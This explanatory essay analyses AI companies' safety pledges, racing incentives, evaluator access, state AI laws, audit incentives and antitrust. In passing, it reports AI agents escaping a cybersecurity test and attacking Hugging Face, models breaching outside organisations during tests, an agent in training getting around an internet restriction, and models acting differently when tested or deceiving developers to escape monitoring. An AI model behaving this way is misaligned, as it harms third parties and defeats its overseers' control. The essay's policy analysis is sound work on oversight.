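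Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 60 percent a year, and its rival's lowers them at a rate of 40 percent. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and firms that get ahead of it face the same yearly risk of disaster however large their lead. If both firms race instead of keeping pace with safety research, each gains 0.5 × (60 − 40) = 10 percentage points of profit growth. When the risk of disaster is below 10 percent a year, the extra growth outweighs the danger for them, and no agreement to keep pace can last.

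A firm that slows down alone gives up 0.5 × 60 = 30 points of growth. Between 10 and 30 percent, each firm will therefore slow down if it expects the other to, and race if it expects the other to race. Above 30 percent, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to race permanently.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm's models become visible only after a year, it can race unnoticed for that year and come out half a year's full-speed progress ahead. With a discount rate of 25 percent, the model gives the longest delay that a pact can survive:

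| Yearly risk of disaster | Longest delay |
|---|---|
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 20 months |
| 20% | 3 years 8 months |

At 30 percent or more, the firms can keep pace no matter how long the delay is. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can gain by committing to reveal internal progress, perhaps through an outside evaluator.

Better information can also keep firms from stopping. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) shows this in a model where stopping is permanent. Each firm would prefer to stop second, after seeing its rival stop. Somewhat better detection makes waiting for that confirmation more attractive, which can eliminate an equilibrium in which both would have stopped at once. Very fast detection restores that equilibrium. If the firms trust each other too little, they race until disaster strikes in every equilibrium.

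*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) concludes that the size of a shared disaster has no effect on the decision to race. The disaster would harm every developer equally, so the harm cancels out when a developer compares waiting with going ahead. This is right if the developer expects someone else to run the same risk even if it waits. But if its restraint leads its rival to hold back too, waiting makes a disaster less likely and the harm no longer cancels out.

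### What developers and governments believe

The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's models agree about the danger, but real developers may not. With the numbers above, a firm that put the risk at 5 percent a year would race even if its rival put it at 20 percent and was willing to hold back. A developer would hold back alongside a rival it trusted if it feared a disaster enough, compared with how much it wanted the prize. The more it feared the rival's victory, the more it would need to trust the rival before holding back.

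Several leaders of AI companies have described their situation as an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". In September Amodei called on companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and according to Fudenberg and Koh, Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had already signed a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for such a slowdown.

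These statements are weak evidence about how the companies would act. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma also wants its rivals to slow down, so it has good reason to say it would too. Hassabis was answering a question that assumed other developers would keep their word. Critics such as the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz have warned that government intervention could mainly protect the leading companies' profits, which would give those companies another reason to favour it. The employees' statement is less open to that objection, but employees don't decide how fast their companies move.

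Governments have been less clear about how much they fear disaster. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, called for a global system of AI governance. That could reflect a fear of disaster, but a country that thought it was behind would also welcome rules that slowed the leader. The US administration has emphasized light regulation and American technological leadership. It would take that position if it thought the risk of disaster was small, or if it thought the risk was large but did not trust China to hold back.

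## Promises made by AI companies, alone and together

Besides saying they would slow down if everyone else did, AI companies have published safety policies, given powers to trusts and nonprofit boards, and signed joint commitments. Each promise is only as credible as the chance that someone would notice a breach and penalize the company. Credibility also depends on who can change the promise, since a company that can rewrite its own policy can remove a duty just before it falls due and so never has to breach it.

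### Help for a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AI development would become a race with no time for safety. The Charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. It said a typical trigger for the promise might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

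A leader that believed this promise could be more careful, because its closest pursuer would drop out. But OpenAI itself decides whether the rival is close enough and whether its values are good enough. The rival has no contract to sue on, and OpenAI would have to give up the race just when the prize was nearest. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, wrote that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was winning the race. OpenAI was still competing with it. That may not be a breach, since OpenAI could argue that nobody is close to AGI yet, or that it is level with Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI has broken its promise or whether the promise doesn't apply yet.

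Putting a number in a promise doesn't make it more credible if only insiders can check the number. In July 2023 OpenAI promised to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported the following May, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received that much. By then the team had broken up. OpenAI had lost some of its best-known safety researchers, but it faced no other obvious penalty.

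### The pause that Anthropic promised

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, looked like a stronger commitment. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs) by how dangerous they might be, and required stricter safeguards at each higher level. Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its models became more capable before the safeguards were ready. Other companies soon published their own policies.

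Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It promised instead to publish its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that it wouldn't help anyone if the company stopped training models while its competitors raced ahead. If careful developers stopped, the least careful ones would set the pace. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, told the magazine that the change was a sign that methods for assessing and controlling risks were not keeping up with the models. A harsher reading is that the pledge mattered only when keeping it would hurt, and Anthropic withdrew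 it as that situation approached.

This is close to a textbook case of time inconsistency. In 2023 the pledge could help Anthropic attract recruits and customers and influence its rivals, while any drawbacks lay in the future. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how this influence works. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then take more interest in those practices.

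Suppose the pledge immediately brings a company benefits worth 20, and there is a one-in-four chance that the company will later have to pause and lose 60. These numbers are invented. The expected loss is 15, so the pledge is worth making. If the time to pause comes, the company already has the 20, so it compares only the 60 it would lose by pausing with the damage to its reputation if it doesn't. If that damage is 25, it keeps training. Recruits and customers who foresee this will not believe the pledge, so the company will never get the 20.

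Anthropic's defence is that circumstances changed, which differs from time inconsistency. Kydland and Prescott's government breaks its promise even when it learns nothing new. Anthropic did learn some things after 2023, such as how hard it is to establish whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, and that the US government would not soon impose similar rules on all developers. But it always knew it would have rivals, and its policy allowed for them from the start. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The October 2024 version said the company might lower its safeguards if another developer passed the same threshold without equivalent protection. In 2026, having a competitor close behind became a sufficient reason not to pause. Anthropic widened the exception as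 the pledge became more likely to constrain it, and always decided for itself whether the exception applied.

OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has had a similar clause since April 2025, which lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such clauses make sense for each company, but they mean that one careless developer can release the others from their promises.

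The 2026 revision was public, but Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier one that few people noticed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it reached the third. By the time it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, it had replaced that promise with a looser one. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the revision of October 2024. The main version history did not flag the change, although a marked-up document linked from the same page discussed it. Anthropic also said that its current policy defined thresholds for ASL-4, but these lacked the detailed warning signs it had originally promised.

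In a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations early in 2025, after the ASL-4 promise had changed but before the journalist's report, Amodei said, "I think our commitments have held up pretty well" (The Singju Post, *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*). A company can say this sincerely if it counts only breaches of its current policy.

Kydland and Prescott wanted changes to monetary rules to take effect only after a two-year delay. AI companies' safety policies have no such protection. Anthropic's board could revise its policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the new version could take effect immediately.

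### Boards that answer to a mission

The Trust is meant to give some decisions to people who don't profit from developing AI quickly. OpenAI has used a nonprofit for the same purpose. Both arrangements resemble a government giving control of monetary policy to an independent central banker, and how well each works depends on who can replace or overrule the people in charge.

| Body | What it can do | Who can change or override it |
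|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, created in 2023 | Elect a share of the board that grows over time to a majority | A large enough supermajority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board, until October 2025 | Control the company, including the power to dismiss its chief executive | Legally, the board itself under the eye of state attorneys general; in practice, employees and investors |
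| The OpenAI Foundation, since October 2025 | Appoint and remove the company's directors; stop a release through its safety committee | Its own board, most of whose members also sit on the company's board, within terms agreed with two state attorneys general |

The nonprofit's power over OpenAI failed its most public test in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, the company's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but the company's value depended on employees who could leave, much as merchants could leave a medieval port. The employees also had a financial stake in the outcome,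 because they held shares that were about to make many of them rich.

This episode shows that a board with the legal power to dismiss a chief executive can still fail to remove him when nearly everyone else in the company wants him to stay. The directors gave no detailed reasons at the time, which made it harder for anyone to take their side. The episode doesn't establish that they were right to dismiss Altman or that they were defending safety.

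When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, held about 26 percent of a new public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The Foundation kept the right to choose the company's directors. OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general of California and Delaware that directors would consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding matters of safety and security.

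These terms are harder to rewrite than a web page, because officials outside the company would have to allow the change. Their weak point is that a director who sits on both boards has to oversee decisions she helped make.

Anthropic's trustees hold no shares in the company, so they have less to gain from a fast release. But shareholders can amend the Trust if enough of them agree, and Anthropic has said that the required majority rises as the Trust's power over the board grows. The amendment power guards against trustees who behave badly, but it also makes the commitment weakest when shareholders are most united, which is likely to be when caution would cost them all a lot of money. The Trust did not prevent the company from dropping its pause pledge. The trustees may have agreed with the change, and even if they didn't, the power to elect directors is poorly suited to defending one clause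 of a policy.

### Sixteen companies and two lists

Joint promises have an advantage over unilateral ones, because a company that restrains itself can expect its rivals to do the same. In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more companies joined them over the following year. They promised, among other things, to test models for dangers before release, share information about risks, and protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft.

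*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani, 2025) grades all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using what each company had publicly disclosed about its conduct. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent and eleven companies scored zero.

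A zero here means that a company disclosed nothing that earned a point. The company might still have excellent security and keep the details private to protect it. The study is therefore better evidence about who could notice a broken promise than about how many promises were broken. The public had no way to tell whether eleven companies were keeping their promise to secure their model weights. High scores also don't show that the commitments changed anything, because a company that already tested its models would have found it easy to promise to do so and to keep that promise. The same problem made the effect of the International Monetary Fund's Article VIII so hard to study.

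The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were more demanding. Sixteen companies signed at first, including Zhipu AI of China, and the number later rose to twenty. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, with thresholds beyond which the risks from a model would be intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

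Anyone could see whether a company had published a framework. METR counted twelve that had, and the signatories that hadn't suffered no evident penalty. The promise not to develop a dangerous model is much harder to police, because each company sets its own thresholds and can move them. In the Law Merchant model, the judge always knows what counts as cheating, whereas these companies can redefine it themselves. Anthropic therefore changed what it had promised in Seoul when it rewrote its policy in 2026.

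### The accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four layers of "controls and audits" at length. Each company should have:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. These cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into systems.
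2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company fixes what they find.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that the accord imposes no penalties, assigns no agency to supervise compliance and names no auditors. The accord also doesn't specify what an auditor must test. Eastland's *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* notes that the document says companies "should" adopt the four layers. However, the document also says that each signatory is "committed to doing this".

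The government has since given the accord some dates. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, as Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported. On 3 December its members met the companies, and CNA carried the milestones from the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies undertook to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place |
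| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance |

The dates improve the accord because some are easy to check. On 1 January anyone can ask a company who its auditor is. The wording is firmer for the auditor than for the board committee meeting, which the companies only "aim" to hold. But a company can meet every milestone and still have controls that don't work, because the milestones cover only whether the controls, auditors and committees exist.

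None of the four layers requires anyone to publish the auditor's findings. The reports go to a committee of the company's own board, so the first people to learn of a serious failure may be those with the most to lose by announcing it. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards, so they largely control what the promise requires of them.

The main threat behind a voluntary accord is usually binding regulation. The document says that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" in time. A harsh law would serve as the penalty F if companies expected it to follow a breach. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Trump still opposed legislation and that Congress was at an impasse, so the threat was weak when the companies signed. Voters may strengthen this threat. Eastland cites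 a poll in which more than seven in ten respondents preferred candidates who backed stricter rules for AI.

Public promises may also have unintended legal effects. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, argued that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, might be able to punish a company that breaks a public commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was "a start". It does not limit how fast the companies develop AI, although several of their leaders had called for such a limit two weeks earlier.

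### Slowing down on conditions

Their calls followed Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* sets out his plan:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators permanent access like that of an employee, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine models during training.
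- **Coordination among democracies.** Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Amodei thought some of this would need government support for legal reasons.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Seven months earlier it had given up its unilateral pledge to pause, and the essay did not restore that pledge. These positions are consistent if Anthropic is in an assurance game, where restraint is worthwhile only if others also show it. The order of the steps also makes sense, because a developer that doubts its rivals' restraint needs someone inside their offices to verify it.

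Amodei does not yet say what would oblige a company to slow down in his second step. Alaga and Schuett had proposed a more definite scheme in *Coordinated pausing* in 2023. Outsiders or the developer would test each model for dangerous capabilities. Whenever a model failed, its developer would pause certain work, and the other developers would be told and would pause related work too. They would resume only after putting precautions in place. Companies could do this under public pressure alone, sign an agreement, hire the same auditor, or wait for the law to require it. The scheme answers Anthropic's objection to stopping alone, because one company's failed test would also pause related work at the others. However, it gives each company a strong reason to find that its rivals' models have failed and its own have passed.

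Altman responded to Amodei's essay by saying that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes. Governments were less receptive. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown and that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to curb China's development.

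Karpf objected to the plan because it came from Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and would benefit from rules that preserved the companies' ranking while it was ahead. He thought an industry with so much at stake should not police itself. But it would be strange for a company to want embedded evaluators only to protect its lead, since they would expose its own practices first.

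### Six people in the building

Anthropic acted on the first step within five weeks. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information, or the design of the models.

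That is a considerable change from METR's earlier work. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report, Anthropic supplied some internal documents, answered written questions and let the reviewers interview key employees. Reviewers who depend on documents that a company selects can find errors in them but will struggle to find what the company left out.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives another reason for placing evaluators inside AI companies. Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. By then the company may have been using it internally for months. Some dangers also lie in the company's procedures rather than in the model, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but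 its point about timing is hard to dispute.

Control over publication is as important as access. Reuters reported, in a story carried by CNA, that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic then dropped many of these demands in its agreement with METR. It can't veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access still need its approval to publish, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's risk report.

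Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that documents would overwhelm them and much would go unread. He is probably right that they will miss things, but they can deter cheating without reading everything. Suppose a company would save 10 by skipping a safety test and lose 50 if the public found out. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, it expects to lose only 5, so it skips the test. If evaluators raise the chance to one in four, it expects to lose 12.5 and runs the test, provided it can't predict which files they will open. His objection is stronger for mistakes the company doesn't know it is making, because deterrence can't prevent those and somebody has to find them.

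Anthropic, like OpenAI, still chooses its evaluators, and it gave METR access voluntarily. If it withdrew that access, however, the withdrawal would become public and many would suspect the worst, so the arrangement is somewhat harder to abandon quietly than a paragraph in a policy. Altman's pledge also needs watching, because OpenAI could satisfy the accord by hiring an external auditor who sees much less than METR sees at Anthropic, and then claim to have kept both promises.

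### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Several pauses followed that summer and autumn:

- On 7 August OpenAI said that it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra had reached the "Critical" level of its Preparedness Framework in cybersecurity. According to Reuters, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls.
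- On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had stopped some training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that it kept its largest planned training run of this kind on hold until 28 August.
- Anthropic, whose own models had breached three organisations during tests, halted outside cybersecurity evaluations. It also paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).
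- In late September, after an agent in training got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it was pausing all other training and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that it had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These decisions are evidence that a company will sometimes slow down alone. Pausing training for weeks is a significant sacrifice when a rival may be only months behind, and OpenAI also gave up a planned release. Amodei similarly writes that, throughout its history, Anthropic has often sacrificed revenue or part of its lead for its mission. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the near term,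 but adds that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes it has no choice.

The last point applies to most of the pauses. A company whose agents have just attacked another business faces lawsuits, investigations and customers who wonder whether its products are safe. It may want to stop for its own sake until it understands what went wrong. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that sees a high enough risk of disaster slows down for a while whatever its rival does. Such a pause requires no promise and reveals little about whether the company would pause when it wanted to continue.

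OpenAI's decision on 7 August to restrict work on Astra is the best candidate for a promise kept. Its framework already required strong safeguards for a model at the Critical level during development, not just before release, and OpenAI imposed the restrictions before it was certain that Astra had reached that level. But the decision came less than a month after the attack on Hugging Face, so it is impossible to separate the effect of the written policy from that of the accident. OpenAI's sacrifice was also limited, since it began releasing Astra on 3 September.

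Outsiders could see that release and can see when a company cancels one, but they have to take the company's word about training. In his response to Amodei, Musk suggested that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. A company that did this would seem to be holding back while its lead grew in private, which is what its rivals most fear and are least able to detect.

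## Laws, auditors and antitrust: outside enforcement on AI companies

AI companies can rewrite most of their safety promises whenever they like, and outsiders often can't tell whether the companies are keeping them. A law can require a company to disclose what it does and fine it for breaking its promises. But antitrust law may also prohibit some promises, such as an agreement among competitors to slow down together.

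### From promise to duty

California passed the first US law of this kind. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, after vetoing a stricter bill the year before. The law's main duties apply to developers that had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year and trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

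Each of these companies must publish a framework on its website describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law also requires the company to "implement" and "comply with" that framework (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the framework (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*).

Under SB 53, the company still decides what to promise, and it can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law was already in force in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, and did not require the company to keep it.

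The penalty also gives companies a reason to write vague frameworks, since a vague promise is hard to break. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires slightly more than California's law. Under the New York act, a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it.

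The European Union's AI Act applies to companies regardless of what they have promised. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission alone enforces these rules, as Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* explains. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to dangerous models.

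The Illinois General Assembly copied most of California's law in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The act also made Illinois the first state to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Duties August 2025, fines August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 | Disclosure January 2027, framework and audits January 2028 |
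| Enforcer | European Commission | Attorney general | Attorney general, with a new office in the financial regulator | Attorney general, with the state emergency agency |
| Time to report a serious incident | Without undue delay | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
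| Yearly outside audit | No | No | No | Yes |

The three states define a reportable incident narrowly. Most categories require death, injury or a disaster that kills or seriously injures more than fifty people or destroys over a billion dollars of property. The exception is a model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An attack on another company isn't reportable by itself. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the agents had deceived OpenAI.

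### Whether the state laws will last

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because the large developers operate in all of them. President Trump tried to prevent this in December 2025 with an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act days later, as National Law Review reported, and Illinois enacted its law in July 2026.

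An executive order can't repeal a state law. Congress would have to override the law or a court strike it down, and PYMNTS noted that the RAISE Act takes effect unless a court strikes it down. But a company has less reason to fear a fine if it expects the law to be overridden or struck down first. Illinois is the most exposed to this problem because its audits don't begin until 2028.

New York and Illinois let a developer report incidents under federal rules instead of state rules if the federal rules are at least roughly as strict. Illinois also requires the federal rules to include comparable independent audits, so a weaker federal rule would not replace the Illinois audits unless Congress expressly overrode them.

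### What a fine deters

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a hypothetical company with a turnover of $50 billion could be fined up to 3 percent of that, or $1.5 billion. If it had a 50 percent chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most $0.75 billion.

Suppose the company is about to release a model that will earn $10 billion a year after costs, and the required safety work would delay the release. Each day of delay would lose the company about $27 million, so the expected fine equals the earnings lost in 27 days. The company would do two weeks of safety work rather than risk the fine, but if the work took three months, skipping it would avoid losing about $2.5 billion in earnings.

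The same calculation gives a very different answer for the state laws. A $3 million fine with a 50 percent chance of detection costs $1.5 million on average, which the new model earns in about 80 minutes. New York cut its maximum fine for repeated violations from $30 million to $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California lawmakers cut the fine in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly committee analysis. At the same chance of detection, even a $30 million fine would have cost this company an average of only 13 hours of the model's earnings.

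The European figure is a maximum, and real fines may be much smaller. The Commission has to show that the company acted intentionally or negligently, keep the fine proportionate, and take account of commitments the company made in an official code of practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. If the company expects to pay a third of the maximum, the deterrent falls from 27 days of delay to nine.

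Losing the European market could cost a developer more. The Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw a model. If Europe supplied a quarter of the model's earnings and the company had a 50 percent chance of losing them for a year, the expected loss would be $1.25 billion. Together with the full fine, that would deter the company from skipping up to 73 days of safety work. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers to operate without a current disclosure statement, but the penalty for not filing one is only $1,000 a day.

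Lawsuits also add to F. None of the three states lets private citizens sue under its AI law, but New York and Illinois expressly preserve other legal claims. People harmed by a model could still sue for negligence, and a safety framework the company had ignored would help them show that it was careless. Investors might also sue a company that had misled them about its safety work. The threat of a lawsuit is weakest for disasters whose damages would exceed the company's assets.

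The state laws may deter cheating mainly by making it easier to discover. Suppose a company would lose $2 billion if customers and recruits learned of a breach, but they have only a one-in-ten chance of learning about it, so the expected loss is $0.2 billion. If incident reports, whistleblowers and audits raise the chance to four in ten, the expected loss rises to $0.8 billion, which is more than the expected European fine, even if the state collects nothing.

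All this works only if the reports reveal enough about the breach and customers care about it. Companies may remove trade secrets and security details from what they publish, but they must describe the kind of information they removed where they can do so safely. They must also send the states summaries of the risks from models they use internally, normally every three months, but the public can't obtain these summaries. So officials may learn about a dangerous secret lead long before customers do.

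### Paying an auditor to find fault

An auditor can raise the chance of detection only if it is willing to report what it finds. It may earn more by protecting the company it audits, just as the Law Merchant could profit from hiding a cheat's record.

Suppose an AI company pays its auditor $2 million a year, and the auditor discounts future income by a factor of δ = 0.8 a year. Future fees are then worth 2 × 0.8/0.2 = $8 million today. If an honest, critical report would carry a 50 percent chance of losing the client, it would cost the auditor $4 million on average. Having a second team re-check one audit in five could make honesty worthwhile if a false report would cost the auditor at least $20 million in lost business and penalties when caught.

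In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested reforms of this kind in the Indian state of Gujarat. Certain factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose its auditor and paid it directly. Under this system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, such as soot and dust, but independent measurements showed that 59 percent did.

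The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers randomly selected about half of them for a new system that changed several things:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool instead of payment from the plant.
- A separate team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

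Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the legal limit. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down.

This is strong evidence that the way auditors are chosen and paid affects what they report. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from hiring more honest people. But the researchers introduced the changes together, so the results can't show, for example, how much random assignment would have achieved without the re-checks.

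Illinois adopted few of these features, and the White House accord even fewer:

| | Gujarat experiment | Illinois SB 315 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor | Researchers, at random | The company | The company |
| Who pays | A central pool | The company, whatever the result | The company |
| Who re-checks the work | A separate team | Nobody has to | Nobody has to |
| Who receives the findings | The state regulator | The state and the public, with redactions | A committee of the company's board |

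Illinois forbids a company and its auditor from holding a financial interest in each other, and it bars the company from making any payment depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent an obvious bribe, but the company can still hire a more agreeable auditor next year. The $4 million loss in the example above came entirely from the risk of not being rehired, so the Illinois rules would not reduce it.

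The auditor can see the unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law, and any other material the auditor reasonably needs. The company may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require the auditor to read documents on its premises. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The attorney general also receives the redacted copy, so the company initially decides what the official who might sue it can read. But the law protects any unredacted copies in the state's possession from public disclosure, so its drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

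What the auditors measure may matter even more. In Gujarat they measured pollution directly, whereas Illinois auditors will report whether a company has "substantially complied" with the law, including the framework it wrote. A company with a weak framework could pass even if its models were dangerous. AI audits are also harder to re-check. A second team can measure the same chimney with the same instrument, but experts have no equally settled test for whether a model might escape its developer's control.

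Some of the Gujarat reforms could still work. Illinois and New York already charge large developers a share of the cost of running their laws, and a similar levy could fund a central pool to pay auditors. A state agency could also assign auditors at random, though this would make little difference if only two or three organisations were competent to do the work. In that case, having a second auditor repeat part of each audit might be more useful.

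### When slowing down is a conspiracy

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Competitors who agree to produce less can charge more, and an agreement to release better AI models more slowly could have the same effect. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that the legality of such an agreement would depend heavily on which of two tests a court applied.

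If a court saw an agreement among AI companies as a "naked" restriction, one whose only purpose was to limit output, it would condemn the agreement without considering its benefits. Courts treat price fixing this way. Holland & Knight, a law firm, doubts that a safety justification would save a naked restriction. Under the rule of reason, the court would instead weigh the agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. A court would be more likely to apply this rule if the companies did safety research together but each decided for itself when to release its models.

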